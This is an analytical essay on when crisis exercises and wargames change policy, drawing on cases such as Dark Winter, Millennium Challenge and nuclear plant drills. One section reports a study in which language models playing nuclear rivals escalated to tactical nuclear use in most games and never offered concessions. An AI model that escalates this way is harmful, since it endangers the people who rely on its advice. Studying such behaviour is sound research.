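US smallpox vaccine policy changed quickly after Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came in between, so the exercise may not have caused the change. In October the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, asked Congress for $509 million to build a stockpile of 300 million doses, enough for every American. The following month his department signed a contract for 155 million doses.

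In the eleven weeks between the exercise and 11 September, the organisers took their case to Washington, but the government apparently left its existing vaccine contract as it was. This suggests that most of the later money and urgency came because of the attacks. It doesn't prove that the exercise would have failed without them, because federal budgets rarely change in eleven weeks.

The September 11 and anthrax attacks don't explain why so much of the money went to smallpox, because the hijackers used aircraft and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Dark Winter had shown influential people what a contagious weapon could do, which probably helped direct money to smallpox. But several of them had heard the argument before. D. A. Henderson, who led the global campaign that eradicated smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre behind the exercise, had warned about the virus since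 the late 1990s. So had Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet weapons programme. Thompson brought Henderson into the government that autumn, so Henderson could have made the case for vaccine even without the exercise.

The attacks therefore probably account for most of the speed and size of the purchase, while the exercise deserves some credit for the choice of disease. Buying the vaccine took one decision and a budget, but the later vaccination plan needed hundreds of thousands of people to stay worried about smallpox, and the urgency did not last. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but only around 40,000 volunteered, as many doubted the threat and feared side effects.

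### How a licence enforces repairs

The American system for nuclear plants also began with a real emergency. During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, officials gave confused and contradictory advice about evacuation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its emergency rules the following year. The NRC may not let a reactor operate unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant and the surrounding authorities can and will protect the public in an emergency.

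The system works as follows:

1. Every two years the operator tests its emergency plan in an exercise, and the state and local authorities near the plant test theirs. The operator sends its scenario to the NRC at least 60 days in advance.
2. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, while FEMA evaluators watch the outside authorities. Both use written standards. For example, plant staff must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.
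3. The operator reviews its own performance and must correct any weaknesses it finds. NRC inspectors compare this review with what they saw, and they can cite the operator for missing a weakness.
4. FEMA grades the faults of the outside authorities. If a fault could leave the public without adequate protection, they have 120 days to correct it and demonstrate the correction, often by repeating the part that went wrong. They normally have until the next exercise to correct lesser faults.
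5. If the NRC decides that it no longer has reasonable assurance and the faults remain after four months, its commissioners must decide whether to shut the reactor or take other action.

Operators also pay fees that cover FEMA's costs, so a session is less likely to lapse for want of $15,000. (President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations in May 2025, so some of these details may have changed.)

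A regulator has the most power over a plant before it opens, when it can still withhold the licence. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not exclude exercise results from its licensing hearings, and opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island soon used the ruling. The state and county thought evacuating the area was impossible and refused to take part, so the utility's employees filled the roles of local officials. In the exercise of February 1986, the control team introduced two simulated road accidents on the evacuation routes. News of them travelled slowly through the utility, and its workers reacted late. A licensing board ruled in 1988 that the exercise had exposed fundamental flaws in the plan. The utility revised its procedures, held another exercise that June and satisfied FEMA. It received its licence in April 1989, but by then it had agreed with the state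 to close the plant permanently.

The two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, already had licences, so the four-month limit applied. The NRC started the four-month period in the summer of 1982. Rockland County had withdrawn from the shared emergency plan to write its own, and nobody could show that enough bus drivers in Westchester County would turn up for an evacuation. When the period ended in December, the commissioners gave the authorities more time. FEMA was still dissatisfied after an exercise in March 1983. In May the commissioners announced that they would close both reactors on 9 June unless the situation improved. New York State then arranged for its own employees to do Rockland's part, and the commissioners voted three to two to let the reactors operate.

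The NRC had no authority over the state or the counties, but its threat to the operators gave the state a strong reason to act. Its commissioners had also shown that they would extend a four-month limit to about ten months before they would close a plant that supplied New York. The deadline forced the commissioners to decide publicly what to do about an unrepaired fault, which no one had to do about Pam's buses or the lessons of Cygnus.

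### Do compulsory exercises become performances?

An operator that could lose its licence has a reason to make an exercise look good. It knows the date, its own staff write the scenario, and they can practise the parts that evaluators will watch. Staff may then learn to pass an inspection while the faults the exercise is supposed to find stay hidden.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its emergency preparedness rules in 2011, it acknowledged that exercises had become predictable. They usually built up step by step to a large release of radiation, so experienced staff could guess what was coming. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, made a broader criticism in 2003, after reviewing the Indian Point nuclear plant's emergency plans for New York's governor. He thought officials had designed the plans more to comply with regulations than to protect people, and that the exercises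 did little to reveal weaknesses.

After a fatal nuclear accident in 1999, Japan passed a law requiring emergency drills, and the government held a large one nearly every year. The parliament's commission on the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the organisers had left out severe accidents and combined disasters, partly to protect the industry's reputation for safety. The drills had grown larger but lost substance, and participants told the commission that they had found them useless when the accident came.

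However, exercises can become performances even when nobody requires them. No licence depended on Cygnus, yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that British exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". The American plants' record also includes failures, such as the slow reaction at Shoreham, that would not have shown up if the exercises had been purely for show. The practice also seems to have helped in at least one real emergency. In 1985 officials in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, used the plan for a nearby nuclear plant to evacuate about 10,000 people from the toxic smoke of a fire at a sewage works. The nuclear industry often cites this case, but nobody knows how the evacuation would have gone without the exercises.

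The NRC has changed its rules to make it harder for operators to treat exercises as performances. Since 2011 operators have had to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, which must include an attack on the plant, an emergency that escalates quickly and one with little or no release of radiation. Self-review also helps, because an operator that admits a mistake and corrects it usually avoids a penalty, while one that overlooks it risks a citation. Operators have less reason to admit faults that are expensive to repair, because they must then pay to fix them.

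Japan's law required officials to hold drills, but it did much less to make anyone find and correct faults. The American rules penalize uncorrected faults, which probably explains part of the difference. However, those rules have never been put to a comparable test, because no American plant has had a large release of radiation since they took effect.

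## How much can an exercise prove?

Leaders are right to distrust an exercise offered as a forecast. One run can be enough to show that a plan can fail, and officials can often check the fault without relying on the exercise. Estimating how often the plan would fail takes many runs, and even then the estimate applies to a game with an invented scenario and fallible umpires.

### Finding a gap and making a forecast

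Dark Winter simulated a fictional epidemic, but it also revealed a real shortage of vaccine. An official who dismissed the size of the epidemic could still order more vaccine because of the shortage.

An exercise designed to find gaps can also mislead. Almost any plan fails if the organisers add enough bad luck, so an official needs to ask whether the events that broke it are plausible and how much a repair would cost. An exercise in which nothing goes wrong proves even less, because players can only find faults in the stages they rehearse. Cygnus, for example, skipped containment, so it could not reveal faults in that stage.

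The Sigma games of 1964 are harder to classify because critics could fairly reject them as a forecast, but the planners could still have checked whether their plan had a next step if Hanoi responded to the bombing by sending more troops.

### What a few runs are worth

Suppose an organiser plays a game four times and the plan fails every time. This is good evidence against a true failure rate of 20% in that game, but it is compatible with a rate of one half, so it doesn't show that the plan nearly always fails. Even if the rate were only 47%, four failures in a row would turn up about one time in 20, because 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05. Statisticians call 47% the one-sided 95% lower bound for this result.

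The same reasoning applies to things that never happen in an exercise. If no player uses a nuclear weapon in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, since 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is also about 0.05. To show that a plan fails at least 90% of the time, an organiser would need 29 failures in 29 runs. Bombing failed in both Sigma games of 1964, which gives a lower bound of only 22% on its failure rate.

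Even these figures are generous, because they hold only if the runs are independent. The same agency ran both Sigma games, and some people played in both. If a control team believes that bombing stiffens an enemy's resolve, ten runs will mostly reflect that belief. Extra runs reduce random error, but they don't correct an error in the rules. The 47% describes what such players do in that game, and applying it to a real war requires a separate argument.

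### How a game goes wrong

The choice of scenario limits what officials can learn from an exercise. The organisers of Japan's nuclear drills left out severe accidents, so the drills never showed officials that their plans would fail in one.

The control team can rule wrongly or give way to someone senior. In 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) repeats a story that the umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese carriers to avoid offending their superiors. Masatake Okumiya, one of the umpires, gave a different account in a book he wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida. He said he had ruled that aircraft from the island scored nine hits and sank two carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, reduced the hits to three, which left only one carrier sunk, and that carrier reappeared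 in the next part of the games.

The exercise was flawed because Ugaki, an admiral with a stake in the plan, could overrule the umpire without giving a reason. His ruling itself wasn't absurd. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers at Midway that June, but aircraft from the island hit none of them, and dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Because of those losses, the story is usually told as a warning about arrogance.

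Players defer to rank as well. A colonel may keep quiet about a bad plan when the general who wrote it is at the table, and the report of the game will then record agreement.

Sponsors who want a particular result are a more general problem. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) draws on research into scientific fraud, which found the same three risk factors in nearly every case: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three apply to military wargaming. The group, experienced wargamers themselves, added that risk factors do not prove deceit. They worried most about a game that looks valid and leads its sponsor into a bad decision.

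A leader who suspects that an exercise is biased should ask whether the bias helps or hurts the plan being tested. If the rules favour the plan and it still fails, the failure is more convincing than it would be in a fair game, but if it succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the plan would work.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Both of these things happened in Millennium Challenge, an exercise held in the summer of 2002 by U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together. Congress had required the exercise, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and some in simulations. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information would let American forces win quickly.

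*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of both sides, based on interviews with most of the senior officials. The scenario was set in 2007, and a blue team of 350 people faced a fictional enemy widely taken to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team of 90. General William Kernan, who headed the command, had personally chosen him and announced beforehand that red could win.

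Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. His attack overwhelmed the ships' defences and sank 19 of them (16 in other accounts), including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes. Kernan then had the control team refloat the ships.

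Van Riper set out his complaint that August in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The public could read it only in 2024, when the National Security Archive (2024) announced its release. He wrote that the control team had counted just four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. It had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF stands for joint task force.)

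The rules for night fighting changed repeatedly within a few days, and one version let blue but not red start combat. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. When blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

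Against ballistic missiles, blue even used 117 ship-launched interceptors that would not have existed, since the navy did not expect to receive its first 50 suitable ones until 2008. Van Riper warned that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from the success of blue's missile defence.

The organisers had a reasonable defence for refloating the fleet. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a real landing and were available for only 36 hours. If the exercise had stopped when the fleet sank, they would have lost their training and the command could not have tested most of its concepts. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. He also said the event was never about winning and that he regretted using the words "free play", while his deputy denied that anyone had rigged the results.

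The organisers could also object to the first strike. According to the Wikipedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, peacetime shipping lanes had forced the simulated fleet close to red's shore, which made the attack easier. Van Riper admits in his report that another flaw helped him, because the linked simulations did not let blue's ships shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer recounted the losses without any hits from those missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the flaw made little difference to the scale of the defeat. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the fleet's position in a similar way.

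Van Riper wasn't neutral either. He was a well-known sceptic of the concepts and wanted to expose their flaws. He also distrusted the command because of an exercise the year before. Control told him then that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, even though blue's commander never knew where they were. The command later told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas.

His strike is still good evidence that a fleet in a narrow gulf could lose to a massed attack with fairly simple weapons. One run was enough to show this, and blue lost despite having equipment from the future, but one run gives little evidence of how often such an attack would work. Refloating the ships did not invalidate the finding, because organisers can record a defeat and then reset the game to learn something else.

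U.S. Joint Forces Command's own 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* conceded that the scripting behind the later victories "ensured a blue team operational victory", as Zenko quotes it. Yet the report's opening calls the event the most "realistic assessment" of the command's concepts so far, and according to The Spokesman-Review, the report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". In September 2002 Kernan told reporters that two of the concepts and several information systems deserved "immediate investment", according to Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002). Some of that equipment may have worked well, since people can judge whether a computer network helps a headquarters without knowing who won. But a scripted victory could not show that the concepts would defeat an enemy who was free to adapt.

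The blue commander, General B. B. Bell, gave the defeat more weight than it received in the official report. He called the defeat a "watershed" and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in his commands in Europe and Korea.

### What researchers have learned from many games

Researchers can learn more from games by collecting a large number of them. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972 to study why senior officials held back from using nuclear weapons. The players often explained their decisions afterwards, and the government has been more willing to declassify discussions of invented crises than of real ones.

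Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason not to use nuclear weapons. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, the weapons' lack of usefulness in nine, and concern for their country's reputation in eight. Ethics came up in two or three games (the review gives both figures), and the danger of setting a precedent in only one. This is some evidence that officials were calculating consequences more than obeying a moral taboo, though people in a government meeting may not voice a moral objection if a practical one is enough.

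Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint is only surprising if the scenario gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons, and the published description of one game, "Poland crisis", is too short to show whether it did. Another game, DETEX, is more informative because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, yet the players still could not see how using them would deter further attack.

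Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. An exercise played by students or junior staff may therefore turn out differently from one played by the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, designed a game as an experiment. They recruited 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams could disable the rival's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some learned that the rival could do this to them, some faced both situations, and some faced neither.

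No team launched a nuclear attack in the opening scenario, contrary to many scholars' prediction that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. In the second scenario, where the rival had invaded and was preparing its own nuclear forces, 9% of teams did. The share was 21% among teams that had only the cyberattack, 11% among those that had both the cyberattack and the vulnerability, and zero among those without the cyberattack. Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, although some handed launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems, which could start a war by accident.

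If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% and 11% represent roughly six teams and three, so the difference could easily be luck. The difference between about nine teams with the cyberattack and none without it would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. This is much better evidence than a single game can provide, and because teams were assigned at random, the cyberattack probably caused the difference.

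The researchers achieved this precision by leaving out the opponent. Nobody adjudicated the teams' moves, and what a team did in the first scenario had no effect on the second. The researchers also deliberately made the cyberattack unrealistically powerful, so that if players ignored it, a weaker one would hardly matter either. But more than 80% of the teams that had it used it in the second scenario, which probably overstates how tempting a real, less reliable cyberattack would be. The teams were also groups of four to six people who chose their own roles, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, which a real president's advisers could not do so easily.

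### Language models as players

Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

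This 95% can't be compared directly with the 9% of human teams, because the two games had different rules and scenarios. Payne's game always had a winner, and some of its instructions told a player that the opportunity might not come again. Random accidents also made some moves more escalatory than the model had chosen, including both moves that took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give both the same game. Payne cites an earlier study that did this with a crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive than human experts.

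Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and 75% of its eight games with one. With so few games, by the same arithmetic as before, the true win rate could be as high as 53% without a deadline and as low as 40% with one. Its use of nuclear weapons changed more clearly. Counting both sides of its game against itself, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

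All three models have since been superseded, and their successors may behave differently. Payne argues that simulations of this kind could become a powerful tool if researchers first calibrate them against human behaviour. Until then, even a thousand games between models would give a precise estimate only of how those models behave, which a government might want to know if it plans to take advice from them. For questions about human leaders, the games are more useful as a cheap way to find moves for human players to try.

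### Language models as judges

Models can also rule on the moves. Unlike a human umpire, who remembers earlier rulings, a model can judge the same move again from scratch. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, used this to measure how much depends on the judge. He took 378 moves from nine scripted games and kept every die roll the same, so only a new ruling could change whether a move succeeded.

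Running the same model a second time as judge changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the judge could adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when the judge set the difficulty itself. Letting the judge set the difficulty is close to the "free" adjudication of Sigma I-64. Replacing the judge with a model from another company changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

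A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. A sponsor who checked whether the judges were too generous overall would have found almost nothing wrong. The models could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein then counted how many rulings each of the exercise's published conclusions depended on. One depended on 15, and its frequency changed every time he reran a judge. Another depended on 190, and its frequency barely changed. The exercise he tested came from his own project. He had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Nobody has shown that human umpires are equally inconsistent.

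His way of counting also works for human games, and a leader can use it without knowing statistics. For Sigma I-64, the count would have consisted largely of one judgement about Hanoi's will, made repeatedly.

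## Which conditions separate the exercises that were used from those that were ignored?

No single condition separates the exercises that officials used from the ones they ignored, but two look necessary. Someone with the authority to make a change has to take responsibility for it, and the change must not force leaders to abandon a public commitment. It also helps if a decision is still open, if the person who will make it takes part, if the exercise has found a fault that can be fixed, and if somebody can demand an answer. But each of these was missing from some exercise that still seems to have had some influence. There are too few cases to tell whether it helps to repeat an exercise or to send its results to senior leaders by several routes.

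### The cases side by side

The table covers 17 exercises or exercise series. A "fault" is something people could repair without changing their strategy, such as a shortage of vaccine, while a verdict on strategy means the whole approach failed. The column on compelling an answer counts only people outside the organisation that held the exercise. In the last column, "yes" means documents or testimony link a finding to a change, and a question mark means the evidence is unclear.

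| Exercise | Decision open and dated? | Did the decision-maker play? | Against a public commitment? | Fault or verdict on strategy? | Did someone own the repair? | Could anyone compel an answer? | Several routes to the top? | Repeated? | Did officials use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval games, 1920s–30s | No | Years before deciding | Partly | Both | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
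| Japanese exercises for Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yes | Yes | No | Fault | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese rehearsal for Midway, 1942 | Dated, barely open | Yes | No | Both | Yes | No | ? | No | No |
| Berlin games, 1961 | Yes | Advisers only | No | Neither | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Sigma games, 1964 | Open, no date | Advisers only | Yes | Strategy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
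| Proud Prophet, 1983 | No | Yes | A secret one | Strategy | ? | No | Yes | No | Unproven |
| Desert Crossing, 1999 | No | No | No | Both | Until 2000 | No | No | No | No |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | No | No | Fault | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | No | Ran it | Yes | Strategy | No | No | ? | No | Hardly |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | No | No | No | Fault | Partly | No | ? | Partly | Partly |
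| British bank rehearsal, 2004 | No | ? | No | Fault | No | No | Yes | ? | No |
| Cygnus, 2016 | No | Partly | No | Fault | Partly | No | ? | Yes | Partly |
| US Transportation Command game, by 2018 | No | Ordered it | No | Fault | Yes | No | ? | ? | Yes |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | No | ? | No | Fault | No | No | ? | No | ? |
| Ukraine exercises, 2021–22 | Open, no fixed date | Cabinet only | No | Fault | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
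| Public Taiwan games, 2020s | Open, no date | Some in Congress | No | Both | No | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly, by 2024 |
| US nuclear plant exercises, since 1980 | Yes | Yes | No | Fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is less precise than it looks. It covers only 17 cases, and eight yes-or-no questions allow 256 combinations of answers, so nobody could isolate the effect of one condition. Most of the cases are also famous, either because the warning came true or because the organisers publicised their success.

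It is also hard to keep the outcome from influencing the answers. Schneider thinks McNamara had already made up his mind by the time of the Sigma games, yet McNamara resisted air strikes until that autumn. If the games had changed American policy, we would probably describe the same months as a period of open debate. A fairer test would be to fill in the first eight columns soon after an exercise, before anyone knows how officials will respond.

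### Direct and gradual influence

Only three rows end in a plain "yes". This is consistent with the work of Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how officials use social research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises her 1979 article, which lists what must happen before a study can settle a decision. Officials must face a well-defined choice, have the authority to make it, and know what information they lack. The study must then supply that information clearly and in time, without threatening strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". She wrote that when research did have a direct effect, it was usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

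The three successes fit her description fairly well. The Pearl Harbor exercises, the Transportation Command game and the nuclear plant exercises all helped people carry out a strategy they had already chosen.

Weiss thought that research more often influences policy gradually, by changing how officials understand a problem. In an earlier article that Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems". Among the exercises, the American naval games are the best example of this gradual influence. No decision was pending for most of the two decades in which officers played them, but some of the players later commanded fleets. Schneider said on the Hoover Institution podcast that the games senior decision-makers played early in their careers have an outsized influence on them.

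Gradual influence is much harder to verify. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) notes that researchers can't observe what officials are thinking, and that officials probably can't say exactly how they used what they learned. Gradual influence can also spread mistakes. Weiss worried that half-understood research might produce "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment.

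### When a game comes too late

Elizabeth Bartels, a policy analyst at RAND, argued in War on the Rocks that games held after officials have settled on an approach come too late. Games are good at producing new ideas and new ways to see a problem, which are most useful while the nature of the problem is still unclear. She was giving practical advice to sponsors and did not test the claim on a set of cases.

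Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that the Sigma game of 1965 ran from 26 July to 5 August. President Johnson had held his main meetings on the Vietnam War on 21 and 22 July, and he announced his decision on 28 July, while the game was still running. The organisers had planned a briefing of a few hours for senior officials, but it lasted only 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of the final report.

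Ordinary research could also arrive too late. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the same panel that McNamara had wanted to know what made the Viet Cong "tick". RAND's researchers conducted about 145 interviews, many with prisoners and defectors, and found that the enemy was cohesive and highly motivated. John McNaughton replied that if this was true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side. By Elliott's account, officials did not act on the finding because the United States had already committed to intervening.

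Bartels's point applies better to choosing a strategy than to finding faults in a plan. The Japanese navy held its Pearl Harbor exercises within three months of the attack, and the late timing did no harm because the players were improving a plan they meant to use. Before Midway, Admiral Ugaki also had a plan and a date, but he overruled the umpire when the game went badly. A deadline makes people pay attention to an exercise, but they may only look for whether it confirms their plan.

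In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered a broader account of timing. As Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Kingdon saw problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as developing separately. Policy can change when all three come together in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often brief. A disaster may open a window, but Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that this depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

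Dark Winter fits this account well. Its organisers had a problem, a vaccine the government could buy and a briefing they could give at short notice, and the attacks of September 2001 created the political conditions. But critics of Kingdon's framework, as Signé notes, ask whether anyone can test it or whether it only describes what happened. In June 2001 nobody could have known that a policy window was about to open, and the organisers might have waited years for one. An exercise held before a window opens can still be useful, as long as somebody keeps the findings ready.

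### Why senior players are not enough

An exercise needs more than important players to change a decision. The Sigma games are the best example, because the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played and the policy still went ahead. Johnson, who made the final decision, did not play, and one could argue that this is why the games didn't change it. But a senior player can also override an exercise, as the fleet's chief of staff did in the Midway war game, where his rank allowed him to change the result.

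Leaders may also invite senior people to an exercise for reasons other than to learn from it. William Bundy later described the Vietnam planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before he was ready. Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that her main hypothesis about Sigma is close to McMaster's suspicion that the games only made the Joint Chiefs feel consulted. The National Research Council calls it "symbolic" use when an organisation collects information with no real intention of taking it seriously, sometimes to delay a decision. However, Bundy was describing the planning in general, and no document shows that anyone ordered the games for this purpose.

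Attendance still helps, because a player experiences the failure directly instead of having to trust a report about it. Bartels argues in War on the Rocks that participants learn more from a game than anyone else. That may be why Weinberger apparently took Proud Prophet seriously. But he also wanted to learn whether the strategies would work, and a leader who doesn't want to know can sit through a game without changing their mind. H. R. McMaster told the Hoover panel that a game's influence depends on the president, who can get whatever advice he or she wants.

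### Findings that threaten a commitment

None of the cases clearly shows officials acting on a finding that contradicted a public commitment. According to Elliott, McNamara later received a much more welcome message from another RAND analyst, Leon Gouré, who argued that air power could wear down the Viet Cong and that bombed villagers would blame the guerrillas. Many of Gouré's colleagues disagreed, but McNamara wanted to believe that the war was going well, and Gouré briefed him regularly. The comparison with RAND's earlier message is imperfect because Gouré was explaining how to fight a war that the United States had already joined. Still, it suggests that whether a finding fit existing policy mattered more than the reputation of the institution behind it.

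Proud Prophet is the best counterexample, since Weinberger probably lost some faith in a strategy he had signed. But both the strategy document and his part in the game were secret, so he could change his mind without a public reversal, which Johnson could not have done over South Vietnam.

The two exercises that contradicted a public commitment, Sigma and Millennium Challenge, also produced verdicts on strategy rather than exposing faults, so it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions. The naval games suggest that the commitment matters more, because they also produced a verdict on strategy and the Navy's planners gradually accepted it.

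Even a fault that can be fixed may still go unfixed. Britain had no law for dealing with failing banks, and although nobody in government had staked a reputation on keeping it that way, the gap stayed open for three years until Northern Rock failed.

### Who has to act, and who can insist

In all three clear successes, a person or office had the authority to make the repair and the responsibility to finish it. In the British bank rehearsal, responsibility was split among three institutions, and Desert Crossing no longer had such a person after Zinni left.

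Hurricane Pam is the strongest counterexample, because rescuers used parts of the plan even though no senior official was accountable for the project. However, search and rescue teams already had that job and could use a draft without anyone's permission, while nobody was already responsible for finding 600 buses.

The claim that ownership is necessary needs some caution because it is partly true by definition: a repair can't happen unless somebody able to make it does so. Ownership is also easy to misjudge with hindsight. In early 2017, an observer of Cygnus would have seen a new readiness board with two departments in charge and might well have written "yes" in the ownership column. The table has "partly" because the board later stopped meeting for a year. Naming an owner at the start is therefore not enough, since the owner must still have the staff, money and interest to continue a year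 or two later.

An exercise is more likely to be used when an outsider can compel officials to respond to its findings, but few exercises have such an outsider. GAO found that no Pentagon office oversees all of the department's wargames. The National Research Council calls it "imposed" use when a rule obliges officials to apply evidence. For example, census results determine how many seats in Congress each state receives, whether or not politicians like the numbers.

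Only the nuclear plants have a "yes" in this column, and they also have almost every other advantage in the table, so it is hard to say how much of their record comes from compulsion. Indian Point is the most informative plant because the state stepped in only after the commissioners had set a date for closing it. But Transportation Command changed its plans without such a threat. Compulsion probably matters most when the people who must pay for a repair did not ask for the exercise.

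### Several routes and repeated games

Desert Crossing's findings were lost when the people who knew about them moved on, which suggests that it is risky to rely on one route to senior leaders. Players from different organizations can provide other routes. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* warns that a game whose players are all "the converted and the choir" is unlikely to spread its message.

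Having several routes to decision makers can keep an exercise's findings from getting lost, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act on them. The Sigma games had players from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the White House, and some of them used what they had learned. In February 1965 a deputy assistant secretary of state who had played in one of the games wrote to William Bundy that North Vietnam was unlikely to give in for fear of more bombing. But nearly all of these routes ended with the same few advisers, who decided what President Johnson would hear, so Sigma had fewer independent routes than its list of players suggests. The Taiwan games didn't depend on a few advisers in this way, because newspapers and television reported them, but they had still changed little by 2024.

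The evidence on repetition is just as mixed. The navy repeated its games against Japan hundreds of times and seems to have learned from them. Repetition had much less effect when the Pentagon reran Sigma, or when British pandemic exercises kept finding the same gaps from 2003 onwards. Schneider argues in the Hoover Institution podcast that Johnson's officials could dismiss a single series, but would have found it much harder to ignore 60 games with similar results. Nobody has tested this, because few organisations repeat a game that often. She said in a Hoover Institution interview that most Pentagon games happen once, or once a year.

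The naval games may instead have worked because repeating them taught a new class of officers at Newport each year, whether or not it made the evidence more convincing. Repeating Sigma mostly showed similar results to the same small group.

### An alternative to adopt

Whether a workable solution is available may matter as much as the conditions in the table. In Kingdon's account, a problem leads to a new policy only if there is such a solution. The Baltic games and Dark Winter both pointed to something the government could buy, while Sigma's players had nothing comparable to offer. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution panel that the Sigma games would have been much more useful if they had explored more options, including heavier bombing and an invasion of North Vietnam. Officials could then have compared their plan with alternatives.

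## What have exercises about AI crises found?

Players in exercises about AI crises have repeatedly found that their government could not tell what an AI system was doing without asking the company that built it. They have also struggled to determine when an incident becomes a crisis, who may switch off private firms' machines, and who is behind an attack. Most of these are fixable problems rather than conclusions about strategy. But the evidence is narrow. The exercises' organisers wrote most of it, and much of it comes from RAND, which has used a single format for its main series.

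### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's "The Day After" exercises are older than the current interest in AI. RAND's analysts first used the format to study nuclear proliferation. They later put security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an invented information-warfare crisis, which RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence has now adapted the method. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The centre had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, one of its researchers. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

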